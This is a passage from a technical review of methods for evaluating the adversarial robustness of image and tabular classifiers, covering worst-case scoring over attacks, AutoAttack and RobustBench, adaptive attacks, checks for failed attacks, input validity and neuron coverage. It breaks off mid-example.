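Even a sound attack misses some seeds that another would break. Take ten correctly classified seeds and three attacks:

| Attack | Seeds it breaks | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 60% |
| B | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 60% |
| C | 6, 7 | 80% |
| All three | 1 to 7 | 30% |

A tester who reported only the strongest single attack would give the model twice the score it deserves. Attack C looks the weakest, but it is the only one that breaks seed 7. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask testers to take the worst result for each seed first, and only then the average:

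robust accuracy = mean over seeds x of [ minimum over attacks a of f(a(x)) ]

where f is 1 if the model labels the attacked input correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Recent papers follow this rule. For example, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports the worst case for each image over four attacks, as well as the result of a standard suite called AutoAttack.

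The suite needs different kinds of attacks. Kurakin and colleagues' repeated attack and projected gradient descent (PGD) differ mainly in PGD's random start, so running both adds little. Carlini and colleagues suggest including at least one attack that uses no gradients, one that uses only the predicted label, and one that transfers adversarial inputs from a similar model. They also warn against testing only with the attack used in training, because the model may have learned to resist only that attack.

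### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. It combines four attacks with fixed settings, so the tester has nothing to tune. They ran it on 49 models without randomness and compared the results with the published figures:

| Component | How it searches | Effort per seed | Models with accuracy below the published figure | Largest shortfall against the best component |
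|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | PGD with an automatic step size | 100 steps | 21 of 49 | 89 points |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | the same search with another loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn | 900 steps | 45 of 49 | under 12 points |
| Targeted FAB | looks for the smallest change that reaches each of nine wrong classes | 900 steps | 39 of 49 | 59 points |
| Square Attack | random search using only the model's scores | 5,000 queries | 17 of 49 | 70 points |

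The automatic step size starts at twice the budget. At set checkpoints, the attack halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving. After halving, it continues from the best point so far.

The second component uses a new loss because the usual one, cross-entropy, can mask gradients by itself. Suppose a model gives three classes scores of 5, 3 and 1. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes none of its decisions, but the probability of the top class is now so close to 1 that the gradient shrinks by a factor of about 10⁸⁴, and the computer rounds it to zero. Croce and Hein's alternative, the difference of logits ratio, is

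DLR = −(z_y − largest other score) / (z₁ − z₃)

where z_y is the score of the true class, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example it is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, both before and after the multiplication. (The targeted version has a slightly different denominator.) On one published model, the cross-entropy attack left an accuracy of 79.67%, but the four attacks together reduced it to 40.22%.

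AutoAttack's result was lower than the published figure for 48 of the 49 models and 0.03 points higher for the other. It was lower by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 points for eight. Its results were also lower than the published figures for all nine randomised models that Croce and Hein tested.

One of the 49 models used a defence called k-winners-take-all. Each layer keeps only its largest outputs and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the input can make the final scores jump. Its developers reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. Robust accuracy was 40.0%, 32.3%, 79.3% and 20.4% under the four attacks separately, and 18.5% under all four together. The black-box attack produced the lowest single figure, 20.4%, which suggests that the defence was masking its gradients.

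RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs AutoAttack on every model it lists and also records the lowest accuracy anyone has found by other means. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, RobustBench lists a standard network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' network has 44.04% robust accuracy. The current leader, a 2024 model trained with 300 million extra synthetic images, has 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked it first in June 2026. On CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench is only 42.66%.

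### Attacks adapted to the defence

A fixed set of attacks isn't enough to test every new defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-tested 13 defences from leading conferences. By then, nearly all developers of defences used adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence being tested, up from almost none in 2017 and about a third in 2018. Tramèr and colleagues still got past all 13 defences and greatly reduced the reported accuracies, in most cases to the level of a model without the defence. They chose the 13 to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not an estimate of how often published defences fail.

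Many of the original evaluations reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The successful attacks were simpler than the ones they replaced and needed no new techniques. Often the main change was to attack the whole defence, including any preprocessing of the input, or to choose a loss that rises as the attack gets closer to success. Three defences also showed that combining a new idea with adversarial training can be less robust than adversarial training alone. This can happen when the attack used in training rarely finds adversarial inputs, because the model then doesn't learn to resist stronger attacks.

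No single strategy would have worked on all 13 defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether AI agents can do this work without a fixed procedure. It gives them the code of published defences to break. One agent broke 75% of the simplified exercise versions but only 13% of the real defences, and a stronger model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences. These rates are for models from early 2025, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do.

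RobustBench's maintainers accept that adaptive attacks can't be standardised, but think a standard suite is accurate enough for most models if the leaderboard restricts which models it admits. RobustBench generally excludes models that use randomness or run an optimisation loop for each prediction. Its CIFAR-10 table gives this view some support, because other attacks have brought accuracy more than one point below AutoAttack's figure for only four of the 98 defended models. However, the table reflects only the attacks that people have tried, and many of the 98 may never have faced an adaptive one.

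Three of those four models add a component to an existing robust network, and so does a similar case on CIFAR-100:

| Added component | Original network, best known | Changed network, AutoAttack | Changed network, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the CIFAR-10 leader | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on another CIFAR-10 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, on the CIFAR-100 leader | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
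| Neural ODE block, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In all four cases, the change appears to make the network more robust when measured with AutoAttack, but slightly less robust by the best known figures. The differences of about half a point are too small to mean much. The fourth CIFAR-10 model, k-winners-take-all, fell from 18.5% to 7.4%.

Other papers can repeat the uncorrected figures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calls the first of these networks the most robust CIFAR-10 model based on its uncorrected 75.28%, although the leaderboard ranks it second.

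### Checks that reveal a failed attack

Some results are impossible if the attacks are working properly, so testers can look for them without knowing how robust the model is. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists five:

- A single-step attack breaks more seeds than a repeated one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no budget doesn't always succeed.
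- Random sampling finds adversarial inputs where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

These checks work best when applied to each seed separately. In the ten-seed example, if A were a gradient attack and C a black-box attack, A would look stronger overall, but the tester should still ask why A missed seed 7.

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, automated checks of this kind. Their tool watches the attack as it runs and looks for six problems:

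| Problem | Sign | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | the gradient is zero or the calculation fails | replace the faulty step when calculating the gradient |
| Unstable gradient | the loss varies by 10% or more, on average, very close to the seed | average over many random draws |
| Discarded success | the attack found an adversarial input but returned a later, harmless one | keep the best input found |
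| Unfinished search | the loss was still improving noticeably in the last ten steps | use more or larger steps |
| Failed transfer | the input fools a substitute model but not the real one | attack the real system |
| Failure without a budget | the attack fails even when it may change anything | choose a different loss |

The third problem was a bug in the four most popular attack libraries. Their versions of PGD returned the last point they reached, even if an earlier one had already fooled the model.

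Pintor and colleagues re-examined seven defences whose original evaluations were unsound, using 100 test images for each. Every original attack triggered at least one indicator. The models' accuracy was 32% to 95% under those attacks and 0% to 9% under the repaired ones. No indicator was triggered in two sound evaluations, one of an ordinary network and one of an adversarially trained network.

They also flagged six more recent robust models because attacks without a budget failed on some images, and Pintor and colleagues called those evaluations unreliable. That seems too strong for at least two of them. RobustBench's best known figures for the models by Carmon and colleagues (59.53%) and Ding and colleagues (41.44%) are still the ones AutoAttack found. A flag is a good reason to try a better attack, but it doesn't show that one exists. Pintor and colleagues acknowledge that the absence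 of flags doesn't show that the attack was strong enough either.

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed a more active check. They plant an adversarial input and see whether the attack finds it. For each seed, the test works as follows:

1. Make many randomly changed copies of the seed well inside the budget, and one or more at its very edge.
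2. Keep every layer of the network except the last. Train a new last layer that gives the inner copies one label and the edge copies another.
3. Confirm that the new layer separates the two groups perfectly. Every edge copy is now an adversarial input for the seed.
4. Run the original attack on this altered network.

A sound attack should succeed on nearly every seed, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 95%. They also run a random search with about the same number of tries as the attack. If the random search does as well, the planted inputs are too easy to find, and passing the test is weak evidence that the attack is sound. If the defence includes a detector, the attack must pass one test by finding planted inputs that escape detection and another by finding planted inputs that the detector flags. An attack that ignores the detector is unlikely to pass both.

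Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 defences, all of which turned out to be weaker than reported. The test flagged 11 of them. Other researchers had already broken nine of those defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two. For one, the original attack found the planted input for only 4% of seeds, because the code let part of the network keep changing during the attack. After they fixed this and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack found every planted input, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%. The other defence used a detector that the original attack had ignored. An attack that also targeted the detector cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

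The planted test missed two flawed evaluations for different reasons. In one, the attack worked properly, but the evaluation aimed it away from the model's predicted label instead of the true one. When the model had already misclassified a seed, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The test can't catch this because the altered network never misclassifies its seeds. In the other, the planted inputs were so easy to find that random search succeeded more than 75% of the time.

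Newer tools combine such checks. *Auto-ART* (2026) detected gradient masking in 11 of 12 known cases. With so few cases, its true detection rate could be as low as about 64%.

### Limits, and what to run first

A threat model for a black-box attacker can realistically include a query limit, because a system's owner can count and restrict queries. Carlini and colleagues note that black-box attacks sometimes need more than 100,000 queries, so an attack limited to 1,000 may fail mainly because it ran out of queries. They see few reasonable threat models that allow a white-box attacker 100 gradient steps but not 1,000. For white-box attacks, the tester should keep adding steps until doubling their number breaks no more seeds. On ordinary small photographs, 100 to 1,000 steps are usually enough, but one published case needed a million.

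This makes the tests slow. A seed that survives all of AutoAttack takes 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 further queries, while an accuracy test runs the model on it once. The simplest way to save time is to stop attacking a seed once it breaks. In the ten-seed example, attack A runs on all ten seeds, B on the six that survive A, and C on the four that survive both, which makes 20 runs instead of 30. The score is still 30%, but the tester no longer knows how B and C would have done on all ten seeds. The checks that compare attacks need those results, so it is worth running every attack on every seed in a small sample.

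Another option is to test fewer seed inputs. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* uses a fixed random quarter of the CIFAR test images and leaves out FAB, and its scores are about 0.5 points higher than the leaderboard's. A quarter of the CIFAR-10 test set is 2,500 images, which gives a margin of error of about 1.6 points for a robust accuracy of 70%. A sample of that size is large enough to expose a broken defence but too small to separate the top two models on RobustBench.

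When there are many models to test, a quick score can help testers choose which ones to run through the full suite. The one in *Auto-ART* took about a thirtieth of the time. Its ranking of ten models had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.82 with AutoAttack's, so the two rankings ordered about 91% of the pairs the same way. That is good enough for choosing what to test next, but testers still need the full attack to determine whether a model passes.

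Testers may also start with the seeds most likely to break to find failures quickly, but this distorts the score unless they correct for it. Suppose a model is unsure about 200 of 1,000 seeds, and attacks break 80% of those but 30% of the other 800. The true robust accuracy is 60%, but a tester who runs only the first group will measure 20%. Testing 100 seeds from each group and weighting the results by group size gives the right answer: 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 70% = 60%.

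The same problem arises when people have to label new inputs and can't label them all. A common rule is to start with those on which the model is least certain, measured by

1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²)

where p₁ to pₖ are the probabilities it gives to the k classes. For the scores 5, 3 and 1 this is about 0.23. If the developers multiply every score by 100, it falls to practically zero, although the model makes exactly the same decisions. A ranking by uncertainty is therefore useful for finding ordinary mistakes, but a tester shouldn't rely on it when a defence may have distorted the model's confidence.

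### The pass threshold

The tester should set the threshold before seeing the results and apply it to the combined score after the adaptive attacks. A model that scores 61% on 1,000 seeds hasn't clearly passed a 60% threshold, because with the margin of error the true figure could be anywhere from 58% to 64%. It would be safer to require the lower end of that range to exceed the threshold.

The threshold also has to be achievable. At the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation budget, every model on RobustBench would fail a requirement of 80% robust accuracy. A 70% threshold may still be unsafe, since a model that just meets it would misclassify about three in ten images under attack. If no available model is good enough for the intended use, lowering the threshold won't make one suitable.

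A second threshold should cover clean accuracy, or developers could pass by making a model robust but much less useful. Bunzel compared 96 of the defended CIFAR-10 models with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar design and found the defended ones 7.6 points less accurate on average. For the 41 with an exact match, the difference was 7.9 points. Bunzel argues that papers should report this difference, because a model with 84% clean accuracy could have lost two points or ten, depending on what the same network achieves without the defence.

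### The record, and repeating the test

Other people can check a result only if they can rerun the test. Carlini and colleagues recommend releasing the code, the exact trained model, every attack setting, and a one-line command that runs the complete defence on an input. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports that, in its review of the ICLR defences, rebuilding them took five times as long as attacking them. According to *RoBIC* (2021), papers rarely specify the attack settings, so hardly any two give comparable figures for the same attack, model and images. The suite should also record the result for each seed under each attack, because nobody can calculate the combined score from separate averages.

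Developers need to rerun the suite whenever they change the model, including any step that processes its inputs. Running only the old adversarial inputs on the new model takes little compute, but it isn't an adequate test. Suppose the developers of the two-feature model retrain it, and its score becomes 2x₂ − 3x₁. The seed (1, 2) still scores 1, which gives the right answer. The stored adversarial input (0.7, 2.3) now scores 2.5, so the new model passes. But at the same budget an attacker can use (1.3, 1.7), which scores −0.5. The new model is less robust despite passing the stored test, because it fails at a budget of 0.2, while the old model failed only at 0.25 and above.

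Pintor and colleagues tested a defence that compresses each image as a JPEG before classifying it. Adversarial inputs made to fool the network without this step reduced the system's accuracy to between 51% and 74%, depending on the attack. An attack on the complete system, including the compression, reduced it to 1%.

Old inputs are still worth keeping because they can reveal real failures in almost no time. They can also expose a masked gradient. The Neural ODE network's accuracy on RobustBench fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers added inputs crafted against the network it was built from. But testers should also run new attacks on a new model's own gradients, and adapt those attacks again if the developers have changed how the model works.

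## Are generated adversarial inputs valid tests?

An ordinary program usually checks that its input meets certain requirements, called preconditions. A square root function, for example, reports an error if it receives a negative number. A neural network, however, accepts any input of the right shape, so a classifier of animal pictures will name an animal even when the picture shows a car. A tool that generates test inputs can therefore produce meaningless ones without triggering an error.

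Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, define a valid input as one that a person who knows the domain can confidently assign to one of the model's classes. A valid input need not be realistic, since a heavily edited picture of a dog may look fake but still plainly show a dog. An adversarial test must also keep the label of the original input. If a handwritten 5 is changed into a clear 1, the picture is valid but no longer matches its original label.

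Most test generators check neither property. They compare the model's answer with the seed's label, which gives wrong results when the change alters what the picture shows. Suppose the seed is a 5:

| What people see in the changed picture | Model's answer | Automatic verdict | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | failure | failure |
| 1 | 1 | failure | pass |
| 1 | 5 | pass | failure |
| no digit | 1 | failure | none, because no label is right |

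If a generated picture is labeled "5" but people see a 1, the test wrongly records a failure when the model classifies it as a 1. Developers who then retrain the model to label such pictures "5" will make the model worse.

### What people see in generated images

Riccio and Tonella measured how often this happens with five test generators. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels directly. DeepXplore alters the brightness or adds patches, while DLFuzz adds slight noise. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations use a generative model, a network trained to turn a short list of numbers (a latent vector) into an image like those in its training data. Sinvad changes one of these numbers at random, and Feature Perturbations changes the output of the generator's early layers. DeepJanus converts a digit into a line drawing, moves the drawing's control points and converts it back into pixels.

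Each tool produced 100 misclassified images from handwritten 5s and another 100 from 5s in SVHN, a set of house numbers cropped from street photographs. All except DeepJanus also produced 20 from ImageNet photographs of pizza. Riccio and Tonella recruited 220 people online, and two of them judged each image. For the handwritten digits and house numbers, the judges chose one of the ten digits or said the image showed none. Riccio and Tonella left out images if the two judges disagreed about validity, which happened for 27% of the house numbers.

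In this table, the first figure in each cell is the share of images that people considered valid. The second is the share of valid images that kept the seed's label.

| Tool | Method | Handwritten digits | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | pixels | 81% / 92% | 77% / 79% | 90% / 94% |
| DLFuzz | pixels | 100% / 99% | 96% / 50% | 100% / 95% |
| Sinvad | generative | 100% / 58% | 90% / 9% | 60% / 83% |
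| Feature Perturbations | generative | 99% / 54% | 81% / 46% | 100% / 100% |
| DeepJanus | line drawing | 100% / 93% | 61% / 9% | not run |

On average, only 38% of the valid house-number images kept their label. When the invalid images are included, roughly a third of the failures the tools reported on house numbers were real.

The pixel-changing tools preserved labels much better than the generative ones on both sets of digits. When a generative model's latent vector changes, the model tends to produce another well-formed digit, which may differ from the seed. Most of Sinvad's house numbers were recognizable as house numbers, but 91% of the valid ones showed a different digit from the seed. Half of DLFuzz's valid house numbers also lost their label, even though its pixel changes were small. The house-number images are small and often blurred, which may explain why so little noise was enough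 to change the label.

Riccio and Tonella nevertheless consider pixel-changing tools more relevant to security testing than to functional testing, which checks how a system handles ordinary use. An attacker can produce such changes, but a working camera rarely will. These tools also stay close to existing images, so they leave much of the input space untested. Riccio and Tonella suggest creating new images with a generative model, checking their validity, then using them as seeds for a pixel-changing tool.

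The exact percentages may not apply to other data. All the seeds for a given image set came from one class, and each tool made only 20 ImageNet images. People labelled the ImageNet images by choosing between the seed's class, the model's predicted class, another object and no object, so the options gave them a strong hint.

### Checking validity with software

People can't inspect every generated input, so some testers use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. An autoencoder trained on handwritten digits should rebuild a new digit well and a picture of a shoe badly. A validator rejects an input if the quality of the rebuilt image is below a threshold.

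In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) choose the threshold using a second set of images that are certainly invalid, such as photographs of clothes for a digit classifier. They try many thresholds and keep the one that best separates the two sets. Another validator, SelfOracle, needs no invalid examples. It fits a curve to the reconstruction errors on the training data, and the tester chooses a false-alarm rate, which Riccio and Tonella set at 0.01%.

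Riccio and Tonella ran both validators on all the generated images. Averaged over the three image sets, the validators accepted 84% of the images and agreed with people 78% of the time. Riccio and Tonella call this a good match, but a validator that accepted every image would have agreed with people 88% of the time by the same calculation, because people considered most of the images valid.

The validators were also poor at finding invalid images. People agreed on the validity of 914 images and judged 95 of them invalid. SelfOracle rejected 29 of those 95, all of them house numbers made by DeepJanus. It rejected 75 of the 76 images in that group, including 46 that people judged valid. It accepted all 65 invalid images outside the group. Dola and colleagues' validator rejected 40 of the 95, including 30 from the DeepJanus group.

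Dola and colleagues' validator and SelfOracle both did worst on DeepXplore's handwritten digits. People judged 18 of the 93 images invalid, but both validators accepted all 18. People judged the other 75 valid, but Dola and colleagues' validator rejected 65 of them and SelfOracle rejected 60.

An autoencoder checks whether an image resembles the training data, while people check whether they can recognise what it shows. The original handwritten digits have a perfectly black background, so the autoencoder can reject a readable digit because of a little grey noise. With ImageNet, it can accept a meaningless patchwork of familiar parts, because the photographs contain so many textures that it can rebuild almost anything. Neither check covers whether the label has changed, so a 5 that has become a perfect 1 should pass both easily.

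These errors affect how to interpret Dola and colleagues' main finding, that their validator rejected an average of 42% of generated tests. The tests came from DeepXplore, DLFuzz and a third tool, DeepConcolic, and were generated for eight networks that classify digits or house numbers. For three of the four networks that classify handwritten digits, the validator rejected 36–46% of DLFuzz's tests, but for the fourth it rejected under 1%. A validator based on a different generative model rejected all of DLFuzz's digits, yet when people in Riccio and Tonella's study agreed about a DLFuzz digit, they always judged it valid. The 42% is therefore better understood as the share of tests that don't resemble the training data than as the share that nobody could label.

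Dola and colleagues also found that the rejected tests could raise coverage scores. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that a test suite activates. On a network with 52 neurons, 100 accepted DeepXplore tests activated 36 of them, or 69%. Adding 100 rejected tests raised this to 42, or 81%. Across all the networks, tools and four coverage measures, rejected tests achieved at least as much coverage as accepted ones in 72% of comparisons. In an ordinary program, invalid inputs mostly exercise the code that checks inputs and handles errors. In a network, they pass through the same neurons as valid inputs, so a tester who aims for high coverage may favour tests that don't resemble real inputs.

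To avoid generating such tests, Dola and colleagues added the validator's score to the quantity that DeepXplore tries to increase:

new objective = DeepXplore's objective + λ · p(x)

where p(x) measures how well the autoencoder can rebuild the input x, and λ sets how much this matters. From the same 200 seeds, the new version produced 5.6 times as many accepted tests for handwritten digits and 1.6 times as many for house numbers. The average time per accepted test fell from 4.7 minutes to 1.7. But the same validator guided the search and judged the results, so these figures don't show that people would find more of the tests valid.

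### Attacked photographs that people misread

Most of the software-testing tools discussed so far don't strictly limit how much they change an input. Security researchers do set a limit, and they usually assume that changes within it preserve the label. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, checked this assumption for the standard CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255. They examined their own network, whose robust accuracy of 73.71% was the highest reported at the time.

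Under AutoAttack, the network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions of these images. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the correct label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the network's 2,629 apparent failures (about 28%) were on invalid images.

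In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. Bartoldson and colleagues call these images deceptive, because the attack had produced a recognisable object of another class. The others are ambiguous and show no clear object.

Images that no longer show their labelled class limit how high robust accuracy can go. If 727 of the 10,000 images are like this, a model that labels all the others correctly scores 92.7%, plus whatever it gains by luck. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would average 90.46%, assuming people correctly label every attacked image that the network got right. By this estimate, the network is about 17 points below human performance, compared with 26 points below a perfect score.

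A separate calculation gave a similar limit. Bartoldson and colleagues trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data, and fitted the formula

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where L is the loss, N the number of weights in the network and D the number of training images. The other symbols are fitted constants. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero but E remains. For training images of the best possible quality, the remaining loss corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. Reaching human performance by scaling alone would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which they consider impractical.

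The agreement between the two estimates is suggestive, but the panel was only three people from the research team. They also misread more than a tenth of the unattacked photographs, so some were difficult even before the attack.

Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's score to 7,371 / 9,273 = 79.49%. This is probably slightly too high, because nobody checked the 7,371 correctly classified images for invalid ones, which should also be removed. Bartoldson and colleagues propose dropping the affected images from the benchmark, but an attack on another network would change each image differently and might make others invalid. A tester can instead show people a random sample of each model's failures. This matters most for strong models, because earlier research cited in the paper found that attacks on hardened networks fool people more easily.

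### Should testers keep unlikely inputs?

Some researchers want tests to resemble the inputs that a model will meet in use, an approach called distribution-aware testing. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning*, argue that testers otherwise waste effort on adversarial inputs that will hardly ever occur. They define a model's global robustness as

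R = Σ p(η) · r(η)

where η is a small region around a seed, p(η) is the probability that an input falls in that region, and r(η) is the share of the region that the model labels correctly, with likelier inputs counting for more. Unlike the worst-case definition of local robustness, this is an average.

Suppose 99% of inputs fall in region A, where the model is right 98% of the time, and 1% fall in region B, where it is right 20% of the time. Global robustness is then 0.99 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.20 = 97.2%. Fixing every error in B would add 0.8 points, while halving the errors in A would add almost 1 point, so for ordinary use, developers should start with A.

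If someone is attacking the model, the probability of an input occurring by chance no longer applies, because the attacker chooses the inputs. Attackers can take all their inputs from region B, where most attempts will work, or search region A for the 2% of inputs that the model gets wrong.

Huang and colleagues' method tries to combine likely seeds with an adversarial search. It has three steps:

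1. An autoencoder compresses the training images, and the program estimates how common each kind of image is.
2. The program ranks possible seeds by how common they are and how fragile the model's answer seems to be, and keeps the top ones.
3. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and alters the best candidates, looks for misclassified images close to each seed. Once most candidates fool the model, it also favours those that look more like the seed.

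Changing the goal in the third step helps. The share of candidates that fooled the model stayed at about 60% with the two-stage search, but fell to zero when the search pursued both goals from the start and gave appearance a lot of weight.

The search stays within a distance r of the seed to preserve the label. Huang and colleagues choose r so that any two images in the dataset with different labels are at least 2r apart. This rule only compares images already in the dataset, so it doesn't show what people will see in a new image between them, although Huang and colleagues write that it guarantees the results are truly adversarial. For CIFAR-10, r is 0.03, almost the same as the 8/255 (0.031) at which Bartoldson and colleagues found hundreds of invalid images.

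Much of the disagreement about unlikely inputs comes from confusing "unlikely" with "invalid". A stop sign covered in carefully placed stickers is unlikely, but drivers can still read it, so it is a valid security test. An image that nobody can label is not a valid test of whether the model gives the right label, even if an attacker could easily submit it. To test with such images, a tester needs a different oracle, such as one that requires the system to reject them.

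Autoencoder validators blur this distinction because they reject inputs for being unusual. In security tests, this can remove the inputs that matter. Dola and colleagues' validator would have rejected 59 of the 99 DLFuzz digits that people could read but the network misclassified.

### Malware and tables

With software or tables of data, validity doesn't depend on what a picture shows. Instead, the changed item has to keep working or obey the rules of its format. Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, an extended version of a 2020 paper by Pierazzi and colleagues, set out four constraints for attacks that alter real objects such as programs, and not just the numbers a model receives:

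- **Available transformations:** the attacker can make only certain kinds of change, such as adding code.
- **Preserved semantics:** the changed program must still do what the original did.
- **Plausibility:** an analyst who inspects it must believe that it is a genuine program.
- **Robustness to preprocessing:** the attack must survive automatic cleaning, such as a step that strips out unused code.

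A suite of automated tests checks the second constraint by comparing the behaviour of the original and changed programs. This is a stronger check than a perturbation budget, because deleting a single instruction could make malware harmless. If a model then correctly classified the program as harmless, the robustness test would wrongly record a failure. But passing the suite shows only that the two programs behave alike in the cases it covers.

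Values in tabular data must follow the rules of their fields. For example, a weather column with the options rain, clear and cloudy usually becomes three columns in the model's input, with a 1 in exactly one of them and 0 in the others in each row. An attack designed for images may change (0, 0, 1), which means cloudy, to (0.4, −1, 2), which doesn't represent any of the options.

Silva (2025), in *Robust Machine Learning Against Adversarial Attacks*, a master's dissertation, built a tool called AURORA to test models that use tables. Silva attacked two models that sort network traffic into normal activity and three kinds of attack, using 100 records. One model was CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, and the other was a small neural network. Silva ran each image-style attack as designed and again with its output adjusted to obey field rules. For the neural network, the adjustment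 covered only columns that represent categories. The table gives the share of records that each model misclassified:

| Attack | CatBoost, original | CatBoost, adjusted | Neural network, original | Neural network, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 73% | 9% | 81% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump | 76% | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | not applicable | not applicable | 13% | 2% |

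Most of the original successes therefore depended on impossible records. The models may still be vulnerable, because rounding an adversarial record to the nearest valid one can undo the attack even if a search restricted to valid records would have succeeded. Silva also used an attack called A2PM because it is designed to produce valid tables. It fooled the neural network on 11 of the 100 records, while two of the adjusted attacks had fooled it on none.

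Silva also tried keeping the invalid records but lowering an attack's score when its records were invalid or far from the originals. The reduction starts at a threshold that depends on the units of the columns. Silva rescaled the columns for the neural network but not for CatBoost, so the threshold was about 12 for the neural network and 1.3 million for CatBoost. HopSkipJump's success against the neural network fell from 100% to 0.14%, but its success against CatBoost stayed at 76%, even though it fell to 5% when the records had to obey the field rules. It is safer to treat an invalid record as a failed attack and to restrict the search to valid ones from the start.

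### Generative tests in 2026

Recent generative tools try to keep new images closer to their seeds. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2026) presents LATTE, which compresses a seed and an image of another class into latent vectors. It moves the seed's vector partway towards the other, replaces the result with the nearest codes that its generative model has learned, and decodes these into an image. The main experiments move the vector at most halfway, because beyond that the images increasingly resemble the other class.

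With the same number of tests, LATTE found 2,982 failures in one digit classifier, while the tools Mimicry and Sinvad found 2,451 and 322. LATTE's images also stayed closer to their seeds, as measured by a separate vision network. On ImageNet, the average distance was 0.066 for LATTE, 0.114 for Mimicry and 0.093 for Sinvad.

LATTE counts any change in the model's prediction as a failure, and the evaluation measures closeness without asking people for labels. The changed prediction may be correct, for example if an image halfway between a 5 and a 6 really looks like a 6. Duan and colleagues accept this and treat a changed prediction as a sign that the model is too sensitive. They also distinguish this testing from an adversarial attack, because it aims to find many different failures, while an attack tries to succeed within a fixed limit. LATTE's failure counts therefore shouldn't be read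 as attack success rates.

Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, did ask people to check their images. They studied truncation, which pulls a latent vector w towards the average vector w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

Setting ψ = 1 applies no truncation, and smaller values produce more typical but less varied images. For handwritten digits, people accepted 11 of 25 images without truncation and 20 of 25 at ψ = 0.6, while the average perceptual distance between the accepted images fell from 0.194 to 0.152. For CIFAR-10, the number accepted rose from 13 to 17 of 25, which could easily be chance.

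Merabishvili and colleagues separate robustness testing, which changes an input without changing its meaning, from generalisation testing, which looks for new valid inputs. A generated image that no longer fits its seed's label can't be used to test robustness, but it can still be used to test generalisation if someone relabels it before the tester judges the model's output.

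## Do coverage measures show that a test suite is adequate?

A test suite can leave much of a model's behaviour untested even if all its inputs are valid, so testers also look for an adequacy criterion, a measure of how thoroughly a suite exercises the model. A good criterion would show them where to add tests and when to stop.

Testers of ordinary programs often use code coverage, the share of a program's statements or branches that the tests run. Tests can't reveal a bug in a line they never run. Pei and colleagues give the example of a bug that appears only when the input is a particular 32-bit number. A random test has about one chance in 4.3 billion of triggering it, but a coverage report would show that no test had reached the line containing the bug.

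Code coverage is of little use for testing a neural network, because nearly every input runs the same code and the network's behaviour depends on its learned weights. In most of the systems that Pei and colleagues tested, a single random input ran 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. They therefore proposed counting activated neurons instead of executed lines of code, hoping that tests that activate new neurons would also expose new errors.

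### Counting neurons

A neuron n counts as covered if its output exceeds a threshold t for at least one test x in the suite T. With N for the set of all neurons,

neuron coverage = |{n in N : out(n, x) > t for some x in T}| / |N|

(Pei and colleagues' printed formula requires the output to exceed t for every test, which contradicts their own description.)

Suppose a layer has four neurons, and each one's output ranged from −2 to 2 on the training data. Two test inputs, A and B, produce these outputs:

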